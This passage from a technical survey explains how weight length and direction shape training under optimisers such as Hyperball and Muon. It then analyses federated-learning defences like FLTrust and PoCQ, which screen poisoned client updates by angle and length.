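where $U_t$ is the change proposed by the optimiser, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha$ is 1, or $1-\eta\lambda$ if there is weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Let $\psi$ be the angle between $W_t$ and $U_t$. The part of $U_t$ along $W_t$ has length $\lVert U_t\rVert\cos\psi$ and changes only the length of the weights. The perpendicular part, of length $\lVert U_t\rVert\sin\psi$, does the turning. The old and new weights then form a right-angled triangle, and the angle between them, $\Delta\varphi_t$, satisfies

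$$\tan\Delta\varphi_t=\frac{\eta\lVert U_t\rVert\sin\psi}{\alpha\lVert W_t\rVert-\eta\lVert U_t\rVert\cos\psi}.$$

*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives that a small step perpendicular to the weights turns the weight vector by roughly $\eta\lVert U_t\rVert/\lVert W_t\rVert$ radians, which is the length of the step divided by the length of the vector. A step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by 0.57 degrees.

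Under plain gradient descent, doubling the weights also halves the gradient, so the angle by which an update turns the weights is divided by four. Optimisers such as AdamW and Muon rescale the gradient before using it, so their step size hardly depends on the length of the weights, and doubling the weights only halves the angle.

Training also lengthens the weights, even when growth does not lower the loss. A perpendicular step of length $s$ adds $s^2$ to their squared length, so with equal steps their length grows with the square root of time, as in the random walk and the T5-base checkpoints described earlier. Li shows that under plain gradient descent the length grows only with the fourth root of time, because the gradient shrinks during training. In both cases the angle per step falls even at a constant learning rate.

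Weight decay stops this growth. Each step adds $\eta^2\lVert U\rVert^2$ to the squared length, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. The two balance when

$$\lVert W\rVert\approx\lVert U\rVert\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta\varphi\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

This simple version ignores momentum, which makes successive steps similar and changes the constants. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) derives a fuller version and tests its main prediction with two AdamW runs, one with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.2, the other with 0.004 and 0.1. The product $\eta\lambda$ was the same in both runs, so the angle per step should have been the same, while the weights should have been twice as long in the second run. The training losses nearly coincided, and the measured attention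 matrices were roughly twice as long in the second run. A large difference in length between two models can therefore result from the training settings alone.

### What breaks scale invariance

Real networks are only approximately scale invariant. If a layer adds a bias before normalisation, doubling $W$ but not the bias changes their relative sizes, so normalisation no longer cancels the doubling. The last layer often has no normalisation after it, so the scale of its weights affects how confident the network's predictions are, as in the ReLU network.

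Residual connections make the length of a weight vector matter in a subtler way. They add a block's input $h$ to its output, so the next layer receives $h+F(h)$. Doubling the last matrix in $F$ doubles $F(h)$ but leaves $h$ unchanged. Normalising the sum afterwards removes its overall size but can't restore the original proportions of $h$ and $F(h)$. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* that some activation functions, the layer that turns words into vectors, and the trainable scale factors in normalisation layers make a network sensitive to scale.

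Even exact scale invariance covers only the overall scale of each matrix. Multiplying a single row by ten makes one signal larger relative to the others, which generally changes the function. When two matrices are each scale invariant, rescaling one of them changes the direction of the combined vector but not the network's function. If both have length 1 and we multiply the first by ten, the combined vector turns by 39 degrees.

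### The same function in a different direction

ReLU networks allow a similar change without any normalisation. Consider one hidden unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, so that it computes ReLU$(x)$. Multiply the input weight by 10 and divide the output weight by 10:

$$0.1\times\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The function is the same for every input, but the weight vector has moved from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The cosine between the two is

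$$\frac{1\times10+1\times0.1}{\sqrt2\times\sqrt{100.01}}\approx0.714,$$

which is an angle of about 44 degrees, and the length has gone from 1.4 to 10. Rescaling the other way gives (0.1, 10), which also computes ReLU$(x)$ and is 89 degrees from (10, 0.1). Neither the angle nor the length says anything about behaviour here.

The same rescaling works for any ReLU unit in a larger network if we multiply its input weights and bias by $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$. Rescaling only the first hidden unit of the toy network with $c=10$ turns the nine-number weight vector by 53 degrees. Rescaling alone cannot turn a vector by 90 degrees or more, because every weight keeps its sign and so the inner product of the old and new vectors is positive.

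The rescaled networks compute the same function but learn differently. Suppose the input is 1 and we take a gradient step to raise the output, with a learning rate of 0.01. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so the new weights are (1.01, 1.01) and the output rises from 1 to about 1.02. At (10, 0.1) the gradient is (0.1, 10), so the new weights are (10.001, 0.2) and the output rises from 1 to about 2.

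We can remove this ambiguity before comparing networks by rescaling every unit so that its input and output weights have equal length. This turns both (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) back into (1, 1). Plain gradient descent rarely makes balanced units this lopsided. For a unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$, a very small step changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ by the same amount, so $a^2-b^2$ stays almost constant. This difference is 0 at (1, 1) and nearly 100 at (10, 0.1). However, unbalanced starting weights can produce lopsided units, and anyone with the weight file can create them deliberately.

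Many language models use smoother activation functions for which this trade isn't exact, but they have other parameters that can be rescaled together without changing the output. Wen and colleagues point out that if a matrix directly follows a normalisation layer, we can multiply the matrix by $c$ and divide the layer's trainable scale factors by $c$ and get the same output. A designer can therefore fix the length of the matrix without limiting what the network can compute.

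### Training with a fixed length

Wen and colleagues' optimiser, Hyperball, does exactly that. It is a wrapper around an existing optimiser and keeps each matrix at its initial length $R$. At every step it rescales the proposed change to length $R$, multiplies it by the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights, and rescales the result to length $R$ again:

$$W_{t+1}=R\,\frac{V_t}{\lVert V_t\rVert},\qquad V_t=W_t-\eta R\,\frac{U_t}{\lVert U_t\rVert}.$$

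If $U_t$ is perpendicular to the weights, the update turns them by almost exactly $\eta$ radians, so the learning rate directly controls the angle. Hyperball needs no weight decay. Wen and colleagues applied it to the large attention and feed-forward matrices but used ordinary Adam for word vectors and scale factors, because their length can be meaningful.

Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball mainly on language models with up to 1.2 billion weights. At that size, AdamW would need 20–30% more text to match the loss of Muon with Hyperball (MuonH), while Muon with weight decay would need only about 10% more. In a run with 8 billion weights, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. However, they chose the settings for both by hand, and the two methods differed in the underlying optimiser as well as in how they treated length.

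Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to choose. When Wen and colleagues varied a model's depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with roughly 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. This fits the theory, since a given learning rate now corresponds to the same angle at every size.

The gains were less consistent on a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to train a small language model to a set loss. Hyperball reduced the number of steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, although its final loss was very slightly lower with it.

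### Learning length and direction separately

Hyperball removes length as something to learn in each matrix. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, fix the length and then add adjustable magnitudes back. They write each matrix as

$$W=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_{\text{row}})\,\widehat W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_{\text{col}}),$$

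where $\widehat W$ has a fixed length, $\gamma_{\text{row}}$ contains one multiplier per row and $\gamma_{\text{col}}$ one per column. At each step, the optimiser recovers $\widehat W$ from the stored weights and splits the gradient between the direction and the multipliers. It updates $\widehat W$ with any chosen method, such as Muon, and rescales it to its fixed length. It then updates the multipliers with Adam, at a separately controlled rate, and puts the matrix back together. The network runs on an ordinary weight matrix throughout and can't represent anything it couldn't before.

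Hägele and colleagues ran their basic comparisons on a model with 181 million weights, trained on 25 billion tokens (word pieces), and also tested larger models with up to 1.29 billion weights. Fixing the length improved the best loss under both AdamW and Muon. Fixing the length of each row, each column or the whole matrix worked almost equally well. Adding learnable magnitudes helped further, but most of the total gain came from fixing the length. A single multiplier per matrix was less effective than separate multipliers for the rows and columns, as one would expect if normalisation cancels overall scale but not relative scale.

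Hägele and colleagues then trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These models had 1.2 to 6.7 billion weights, of which 270 to 810 million were active. Muon with their method reached AdamW's loss with about half the computation. It also beat plain Muon, but only part of the reduction in computation relative to AdamW comes from separating length and direction. They also caution that they didn't tune all the learning rates separately, and that they set the baselines' learning rates for larger models with scaling rules they hadn't verified for this setup.

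Muown, a related optimiser, stores a magnitude for each row of a matrix and a separate vector that sets only the row's direction. *Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (Hübler, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) showed that the length of this vector affects training even though it doesn't affect the network. Muown adds each step to the stored vector, which gradually grows, so later steps turn it less. The angle per step therefore shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time.

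Hübler and colleagues replaced this side effect with an explicit schedule in Angular Muown, which keeps each stored row at length 1 and multiplies the step by a number that falls over time. It reached lower losses than Muown, Muon and AdamW in tests on models with 124 million and 500 million weights and on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 billion. In these runs the benefit came from choosing how the angle shrank, since the stored length was never part of the network.

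### Length as a hidden learning-rate schedule

Xiao and colleagues argue that Hyperball's benefits have the same origin. They started from the observation that MuonH is consistently slower than Muon with weight decay early in training and overtakes it later. Hyperball removes the part of each step that points along the weights, which is one possible reason, but they calculated that this part has only a small effect on the angle the weights turn.

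The lengths of the weights had a larger effect. Under a constant learning rate, ordinary Muon's weights grew, so its angle per step fell quickly, while MuonH's angle per step stayed roughly constant. Xiao and colleagues recorded MuonH's effective step size throughout a run, then trained Muon with its learning rate adjusted at each step to match. They also did the reverse. Each optimiser largely reproduced the other's loss curve on held-out text. They concluded that Hyperball mainly changes the schedule of step sizes and doesn't find inherently better directions.

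They also tried to speed up MuonH with learning rates that fell more sharply. This helped early in training but could make the final result worse. They found no direct evidence that MuonH beats Muon consistently throughout training. Their experiments covered only dense language models and the Muon family. They also acknowledge that scale invariance doesn't strictly hold in practice.

The nearest thing to a reply came in September 2026 from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, who had worked on the same question independently. They proved that, in a scale-invariant network, training with free length and training with fixed length follow exactly the same sequence of directions if the two start together and turn by the same angle in the same direction at every step. They then built a method that converts the schedule of one into the schedule of the other, and extended it to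 networks that aren't scale invariant. This gave the following losses on held-out text for such a network (lower is better):

| Learning-rate schedule | Muon | MuonH | Muon with MuonH's converted schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall to zero | 3.217 | about 3.213 | 3.213 |
| Both fall to 10% of their peak | 3.238 | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| Muon falls to 10%, MuonH to 4.7% | 3.238 | 3.221 | 3.221 |

The last row corrects for a difference in effective learning rates. Muon's nominal rate fell to 10% of its peak, but because its weights changed length, its effective rate fell to 4.7% on average. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave MuonH a final rate of 4.7% as well, and it beat Muon by 0.017. But Muon reached the same loss when it used the full converted schedule. This supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation, though Hyperball keeps a practical advantage because a simple schedule worked well with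 fixed lengths, while ordinary Muon needed a more complicated one to match it.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by comparing pairs of runs with very different learning rates and weight lengths but the same ratio $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$ at each step. In each of 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to a billion weights, the average gap between the loss curves was below 0.005. Changing only the random starting weights in one of their standard setups produced a gap of 0.011. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small language model trained with MuonH, likewise reports that matching effective learning rates aligned the losses without any need to fix the length.

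Scale invariance alone doesn't explain why the match is so close. When Liu and colleagues removed one set of normalisation layers, the average gap rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Freezing the trainable scale factors in the remaining layers then made the network more nearly scale invariant, but the gap rose further, to 0.018. The match also got worse when they made the learning rate and length oscillate quickly together. The ratio is a very good guide to the course of training under the right conditions, but nobody has fully explained why.

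*How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) gives the most direct test of length. It studies AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW that also keeps a much longer running average of past gradients, on a model with 124 million weights. With the same settings, AdEMAMix's weights grew to about six times the length of AdamW's and changed direction about six times more slowly. Graldi and colleagues then trained AdamW again, rescaling its matrices after each step to the lengths recorded from AdEMAMix without changing their directions. Once they retuned the learning rate, this recovered most of the difference in final loss. Giving AdEMAMix the lengths from AdamW removed most of its advantage.

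Fixing the length doesn't always help. When Graldi and colleagues fixed it with Hyperball, AdamW improved but AdEMAMix got worse, and the gap between them shrank from about 0.03 to 0.01. The growing length had usefully slowed AdEMAMix's rotation, and Hyperball removed that effect.

The direction of each step still matters when length is controlled. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) combined several optimisers with Hyperball and tuned each one separately, including its step size. A variant of SOAP had the lowest loss at the smallest batch size, and a variant of Shampoo had the lowest at the largest. The optimisers all used the same fixed lengths but moved the weights in different directions.

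The matching experiments also concern only the overall length of each matrix, which normalisation largely cancels. The relative lengths of rows and columns within a matrix affect what the network computes. When Hägele and colleagues let their row and column multipliers train freely, all starting at 1, the multipliers spread over a wide range. Dividing every row by its own length before comparing two networks would remove the differences in length between rows, while dividing the whole matrix by one number preserves their relative lengths.

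## Testing updates for poison by direction and by length

A server in federated learning can't see its clients' data, so a dishonest client can send back any vector. Two of the simplest poisoned updates are an honest update with its sign reversed and an honest update multiplied by a large number. Reversing an update gives it a cosine of −1 with the original but doesn't change its length, so a server that checks only lengths will accept it. The server needs to check both length and direction, because an update multiplied by 100 still has the same direction as the original and would pass a test based only on angles.

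### A small example

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a model that has a single weight. Four honest clients send an update of +1 and an attacker sends −10. The plain average is (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2, so the attacker has pushed the model the wrong way. If the server first scales every update to length 1, the attacker's update becomes −1 and the average is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The model now moves the right way, but more slowly than it should. If the server also excludes the update that points against the others, the average is 1, as it would be without the attacker.

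Excluding the opposed update would have been enough here, because with one weight an update can only point in the same direction as the honest ones or the opposite direction. With two weights, an attacker can also send an update nearly perpendicular to the honest ones. If the honest updates are (1, 0) and the poisoned one is (1, 10), the angle between them is 84 degrees, so a test for opposed updates would miss the poisoned one. The server can instead weight each update by its cosine with (1, 0), which is 1 for the honest updates and about 0.1 for the poisoned one.

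| Server's rule | Resulting update |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (1, 2) |
| Set all lengths to 1 | (0.82, 0.20) |
| Weight by cosine | (1, 0.24) |
| Set all lengths to 1 and weight by cosine | (0.98, 0.02) |

Weighting by cosine alone reduces the sideways push from 2 to 0.24, but the attacker can easily make up the difference by sending a longer update. The update (10, 100) has the same cosine and pushes ten times as hard. If the server sets the length of every update, lengthening one has no effect.

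### How FLTrust works

Earlier defences mostly compared the clients' updates with one another. Krum scores each update by its total squared distance to its nearest neighbours and adopts the one with the lowest score. Trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each weight separately, drops the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. A third rule takes the median for each weight. Squared distance depends on both length and angle, and the other two rules measure neither. A few defences, including AFA and FoolsGold, used similarity between updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes both briefly. AFA weights each update by its similarity to the combined one, and FoolsGold looks for the similar updates that one attacker's many fake clients tend to send.

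Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argued that these defences lack a starting point for trust, since any client might be malicious. Their method, also called FLTrust, gives the server a reference of its own and tests direction and length separately against it:

1. Before training, the operator collects a small, clean set of labelled examples, called the root dataset. For digit recognition, it could pay people to label 100 images.
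2. In each round, client $i$ returns an update $g_i$, as in federated averaging. The server also trains the current weight vector $w$ on the root dataset, in the same way as a client would, to get its own update $g_0$.
3. The server computes the cosine $c_i$ between $g_i$ and $g_0$. The client's trust score is $c_i$ if this is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. The server rescales every $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.
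5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and adds the result to $w$, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$.

In one formula, the combined update is

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(c_j,0)}\sum_i \max(c_i,0)\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

If at least one client has a positive score, $g$ can't be longer than $g_0$, because it is an average of vectors of that length. It also makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with $g_0$. Unlike federated averaging, the formula ignores how many examples each client has, so a client can't gain influence by overstating that number.

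The server judges the other updates against its own but leaves its own out of the average, because a model trained on so few examples would be poor. Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reasoned that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them should reduce the influence of the poisoned ones.

### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image-recognition tasks and one task of identifying a person's activity from smartphone sensor data. By default, there were 100 root examples and 20% of the clients were malicious. Most tasks had 100 clients, and every client took part in every round.

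Two of the tasks used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In MNIST-0.1, all clients have a similar mix of digits. In MNIST-0.5, the clients are split into ten groups, one per digit, and each group gets half the images of its digit, so the mix differs between groups.

Four of the attacks were untargeted, meant to make the model worse in general. In label flipping, malicious clients train on wrong labels. The Krum and Trim attacks, designed to defeat Krum and the two per-weight rules, use updates that push the model against the direction it would normally move. The fourth attack applies the same approach to FLTrust's own formula. The fifth, the scaling attack, is targeted. Malicious clients add a trigger pattern to some of their training images, give those images a label of the attacker's choice, and multiply the resulting update by the number of clients. This is meant to give the model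 a backdoor, so that it works normally except when the trigger is present.

| Task | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, worst untargeted attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
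| Smartphone activity | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The numbers are the share of test examples the model got wrong. With ten classes, 0.90 is no better than guessing. FLTrust's error rate under attack was never more than 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. With plain averaging, the scaling attack succeeded on all triggered images in MNIST-0.5, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with FLTrust it succeeded on at most 3% in any task.

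### Removing one test at a time

Cao and colleagues removed FLTrust's features one at a time on MNIST-0.5 to find out which of them were responsible for these results.

| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Attack tuned to FLTrust | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| No clipping of negative cosines | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
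| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Server's update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Without rescaling, the error stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 except under the scaling attack, where it rose to 0.94. This fits the argument for two tests, since the scaling attack is the only one of the five attacks that works by sending very long updates. The backdoor succeeded only 8% of the time under that attack, so the oversized updates mostly ruined the model's accuracy instead of training it to respond to the trigger.

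Without clipping, the error was 0.90 under every untargeted attack and 0.28 even without one. A reversed update might seem harmless under this rule, because its negative weight turns it round again. The trouble comes from the denominator. After rescaling, update $i$ has a component of $c_i\lVert g_0\rVert$ along the server's direction. Weighting it by $c_i$ and dividing by the sum of the weights gives a total step in that direction of

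$$\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The numerator is never negative, but the denominator can be. Suppose 80 honest clients have a cosine of 0.1 with the server and 20 malicious ones have a cosine of −0.5. The cosines add up to 8 − 10 = −2 and their squares to 0.8 + 5 = 5.8, so the model moves 2.9 times the length of the server's update in the wrong direction. If the sum of the cosines is close to zero, the step becomes very large. This could also explain the error of 0.28 without an attack, since honest clients with unusual data can have negative cosines too.

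The full method was only slightly better than the version that shortened long updates and left short ones alone, so most of the benefit of rescaling seems to come from limiting length. The root dataset wasn't enough to replace the clients, since a model trained on it alone had an error of 0.21. The ablation covers a single task and a single network, but a difference as large as that between 0.06 and 0.90 is too large to be noise.

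Some later designs nevertheless test only direction. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic proofs to let outsiders check that a server combined the updates correctly. Such proofs take less computation when the operations are simple, so clients submit updates already scaled to length 1, along with the original lengths. The server adds up the scaled updates, excludes those whose cosine with the sum is below a threshold, and restores the original lengths of the rest before averaging them. Across three datasets and six attacks, accuracy was on average only 0.027 below that of plain averaging without an attack, but none of the six was a scaling attack. An update that passes the cosine threshold keeps whatever length the attacker gave it, the same weakness that made FLTrust fail without rescaling.

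### The reference has to be good

FLTrust compares the direction and length of each update with those of the server's update, so a poor root dataset undermines both tests. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more and more of the 100 root examples from one class. On MNIST-0.5, the error was at most 0.08 under every attack when that share was 40%. At 80%, it reached 0.86 under the Krum attack and 0.90 under the attack tuned to FLTrust. When all the root examples came from one class, the error was 0.80 even without an attack, presumably because the server's update then pushes the model toward giving the same answer for every input, and honest updates point away from that.

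Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, repeated several of FLTrust's experiments using code from one of its developers. On MNIST, FLTrust's accuracy was 0.95 without an attack and between 0.92 and 0.95 under four attacks, and the Fashion-MNIST results were also close to the originals. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy without an attack was 0.53, compared with 0.82 in the original work, and it fell to 0.32 under the Krum attack and 0.33 under the Trim attack. Rassou and Gonzalez suspect that the original experiments used a pretrained model or a data preparation step that the FLTrust paper doesn't mention. When they gave each group of similar clients its own root dataset, accuracy under these two attacks rose to 0.48 and 0.52. The evidence that FLTrust works is therefore much better for simple images than for harder ones.

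A root dataset is easier to obtain if the operator has already trained the model on its own data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust in that setting in *Federated Art Chase*. They trained a small image network to recognise ten kinds of sketch, then let ten clients fine-tune only its last layer, which has 12,810 weights. The server kept 1,000 of the original training images as its root dataset. Malicious clients added a trigger to 20% of their images and labelled those images as doughnuts.

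| Malicious clients | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Average cosine, honest | Average cosine, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | – | 0.25 |

No client had a negative cosine in any round, so the clipping that was essential on MNIST-0.5 never excluded a client here. The simple formula for random vectors gives a cosine standard deviation of 0.009 for 12,810 weights, so even an average cosine of 0.16 is about 18 standard deviations above zero. Most of the malicious clients' data was clean, and their updates largely agreed with the server's.

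FLTrust worked by giving the malicious updates less weight and rescaling them to limit their length. With three malicious clients, their share of the average fell from 34% to 18%. The backdoor's success fell by a much larger factor, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the difference to the rescaling. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success was still rising slowly when training ended after 50 rounds, so FLTrust had slowed the backdoor but not stopped it. When every client was malicious, FLTrust barely helped, because the server had only poisoned updates to choose from.

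### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible one, $w^*$, for any number of malicious clients. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The expected loss is strongly convex, so it curves upward in every direction by at least some amount $\mu>0$. Its gradient also changes at a limited rate, at most $L$ per unit of distance.
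- Each client takes one training step per round.
- The root data and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution.

There are also technical conditions on how much gradients vary between examples. With high probability, after $t$ rounds,

$$\lVert w^t-w^*\rVert\le(1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w^0-w^*\rVert+\frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

$$\text{where}\quad 1-\rho=\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}+24\alpha\Delta_2+2\alpha L .$$

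$\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure the sampling error of the root dataset and shrink as that dataset grows. If $1-\rho$ is less than 1, the first term of the bound goes to zero and the model ends up within a fixed distance of $w^*$.

Deep networks don't satisfy the first assumption. A strongly convex function has exactly one lowest point, while a ReLU network has many equally good weight vectors because its units can be rescaled without changing the loss. Clients in federated averaging also usually take many steps per round, and their data differ. None of the six experimental tasks met all the assumptions. The smartphone task used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, but its data came from 30 different people. In MNIST-0.1, the clients drew from one distribution but trained a deep network.

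Even where the assumptions hold, the condition for convergence can never hold. The proof sets the learning rate to $\alpha=\mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term of $1-\rho$ equal to $\mu/L$, a number between 0 and 1. If $\mu/L$ is 0.5, the first and last terms alone add up to 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47, so the bound grows by almost half each round. The two terms add up to more than 1 for every possible value of $\mu/L$, and repeating the argument with another learning rate doesn't help.

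A simple case shows that no better proof could give convergence with any number of attackers. Take the loss $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is lowest at the origin. A server with perfect root data has the update $-w$, which points straight at the origin. Suppose every client is malicious and sends the same vector, almost perpendicular to the server's update but with a cosine just above zero. Clipping doesn't remove this vector, and rescaling gives it length $\lVert w\rVert$. The model moves sideways, and by Pythagoras its distance from the origin grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ each round.

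The support for FLTrust therefore comes from its experiments, where it withstood the existing untargeted attacks on MNIST-0.5 with up to 90% of clients malicious. On some tasks, though, the attack tuned to FLTrust could succeed with a smaller share of malicious clients.

### Two tests without a server

Comparing updates with a reference by cosine or distance is now a common defence, according to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026). But a root dataset isn't always available. Hospitals that train a model together, for example, may have no central server and no patient records they can share.

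*PoCQ* (Proof of Contribution Quality; Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) presents a system for such groups that keeps both tests and takes its reference from the participants. In each round, four to six other participants check each update. Each checker compares the update with the others it has received to check and with its own.

The length test works layer by layer. The network that Abed and colleagues used has about 1.66 million weights in four matrices, so four lengths describe an update. The checker divides each length by the median length of the same matrix in its reference updates. A ratio above 2.5 or below 0.1 counts as abnormal, and the update fails if at least two of the four ratios are abnormal. An honest client's update may differ from the others in one matrix if its mix of data is unusual, while a poisoned update is more likely to differ in several. A single length for the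 whole update would hide these differences, because about 96% of this network's weights are in one matrix. The lower limit is meant to catch participants who submit an update without training.

For the direction test, the checker takes the median of the reference updates for each weight separately and computes the cosine between the resulting vector and the update. The update fails if the cosine is below −0.1, an angle of more than about 96 degrees. The threshold is below zero because honest participants with different data can move the model in somewhat different directions. Chance alone wouldn't require so large a margin, since two random vectors of this size would have a cosine within about 0.002 of zero. The checker votes to accept an update only if it passes both tests, and votes from participants with a good record count for more.

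The main experiments used 20 participants, four of them malicious, and images of colon tissue in nine classes. Two of the attacks show why PoCQ needs both tests. Adding random noise to every weight in the malicious updates triggered an average of 5.28 failures per round on the length test and none on the direction test. Reversing the malicious updates triggered 0.36 failures on the length test and 6.20 on the direction test.

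Adding random noise to an update doesn't make it fail the direction test, because in high dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the reference. It moves the cosine toward zero but not below. In one set of runs, honest updates had an average cosine of 0.226 with the reference. Adding noise ten times as long as such an update would reduce this to about 0.02, which still passes. Reversing the update would give −0.226, which fails.

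The following results are for participants with uneven mixes of data:

| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Random noise | 93% | 0.3% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Reversal | 91% | 0% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 4.6% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 0.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
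| LIE | 0% | 0.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% |

PoCQ excluded more than 90% of the noisy and reversed updates, with almost no harm to honest participants. It missed nearly all the updates from the last three attacks, which are designed to produce updates that resemble honest ones. With four attackers, though, these updates did little damage even under plain averaging.

Abed and colleagues also compared PoCQ with two systems, VBFL and LBFL, in which checkers retrain a model on their own data to judge an update. Averaged over the five attacks, 58% of the updates that PoCQ excluded were poisoned, compared with 39% for VBFL and 18% for LBFL. A PoCQ checker took 125 milliseconds per round to measure four lengths and one angle, while an LBFL checker took 253 and a VBFL checker 1,530. PoCQ's average accuracy was 76.8%, only slightly above VBFL's 76.1%, so its main advantages were speed and fewer wrongly excluded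 participants. All these figures come from one dataset and one small network.

The length test is easier for others to verify than the direction test. Every participant publishes the four lengths of its update, so anyone can recompute a length test and expose a checker who lied about the result. The direction test requires the full updates, of 1.66 million numbers each, which only the checkers receive. If a participant challenges a direction vote, the checker must reveal the updates used to decide it.

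PoCQ takes its reference from the participants' updates, so attackers can shift it if there are enough of them. With eight of 20 participants sending reversed updates, accuracy still reached 77.6%. With ten, PoCQ excluded 96% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2%, because the reversed updates pointed in similar directions and pulled the median toward them. Random noise from eleven participants did far less damage, leaving accuracy at 73.1%, because independent noise has no common direction.

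## Why honest and poisoned updates can look alike

Defences that filter updates by angle and length rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Honest updates point in roughly the same direction.
2. Poisoned updates point elsewhere or are longer.
3. The server has a sound reference to compare them with.

If all three hold, an update far from the reference is probably poisoned and the server can discard it. If any of them fails, the server may accept a poisoned update, or discard an honest one from a client whose data no other client has.

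### How far apart honest updates lie

Honest updates can be almost perpendicular to one another. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured this on several tasks, including next-word prediction with text from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. With 50 clients per round, the average cosine between two clients' updates was close to zero. The averaged update also shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clients, as an average of perpendicular vectors would.

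Suppose $M$ updates $u_1,\dots,u_M$ have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Their average $m$ has squared length $M/M^2=1/M$, and its inner product with each update is $1/M$, so

$$\cos(u_i,m)=\frac{1/M}{1/\sqrt M}=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}.$$

If 100 clients send updates that are equally long and orthogonal to one another, each update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the average, an angle of 84 degrees. The similarity is above zero only because the average includes the update itself. If a server compared an update with the average of the other 99, the similarity would be zero.

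Nearly perpendicular updates can still share a useful component. Suppose each update has length 1 and contains the same component of length 0.1, while the rest is unrelated to the other updates. Two updates then have a cosine of only 0.01, but each has a cosine of 0.1 with the shared direction. For a million weights, 0.1 is 100 standard deviations above the random baseline. The server can detect this agreement easily, but it has to accept updates that are 84 degrees from the direction it trusts.

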